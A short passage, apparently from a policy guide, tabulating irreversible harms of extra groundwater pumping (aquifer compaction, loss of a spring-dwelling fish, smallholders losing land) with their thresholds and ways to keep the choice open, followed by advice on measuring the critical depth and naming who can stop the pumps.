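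| Possible effect | Point of no return | Could money replace it? | How to keep the choice open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aquifer compacts and holds less water | When the water falls below a depth the hydrologist names | Partly, with a costly reservoir | Survey the ground before extra pumping begins |
| A fish found only in the region's springs dies out | When the last spring dries up | No | Ban pumping near the springs |
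| Smallholders sell their land after their wells fail | When the land is sold | Partly, but few would return | Lend them money to deepen their wells |

The official should leave out harms that are merely slow to reverse, such as nitrate that will eventually wash out of the groundwater, because those belong in the yearly figures. The region must also be able to measure the hydrologist's depth, and a named person must have the power to stop the pumps before the water reaches it.
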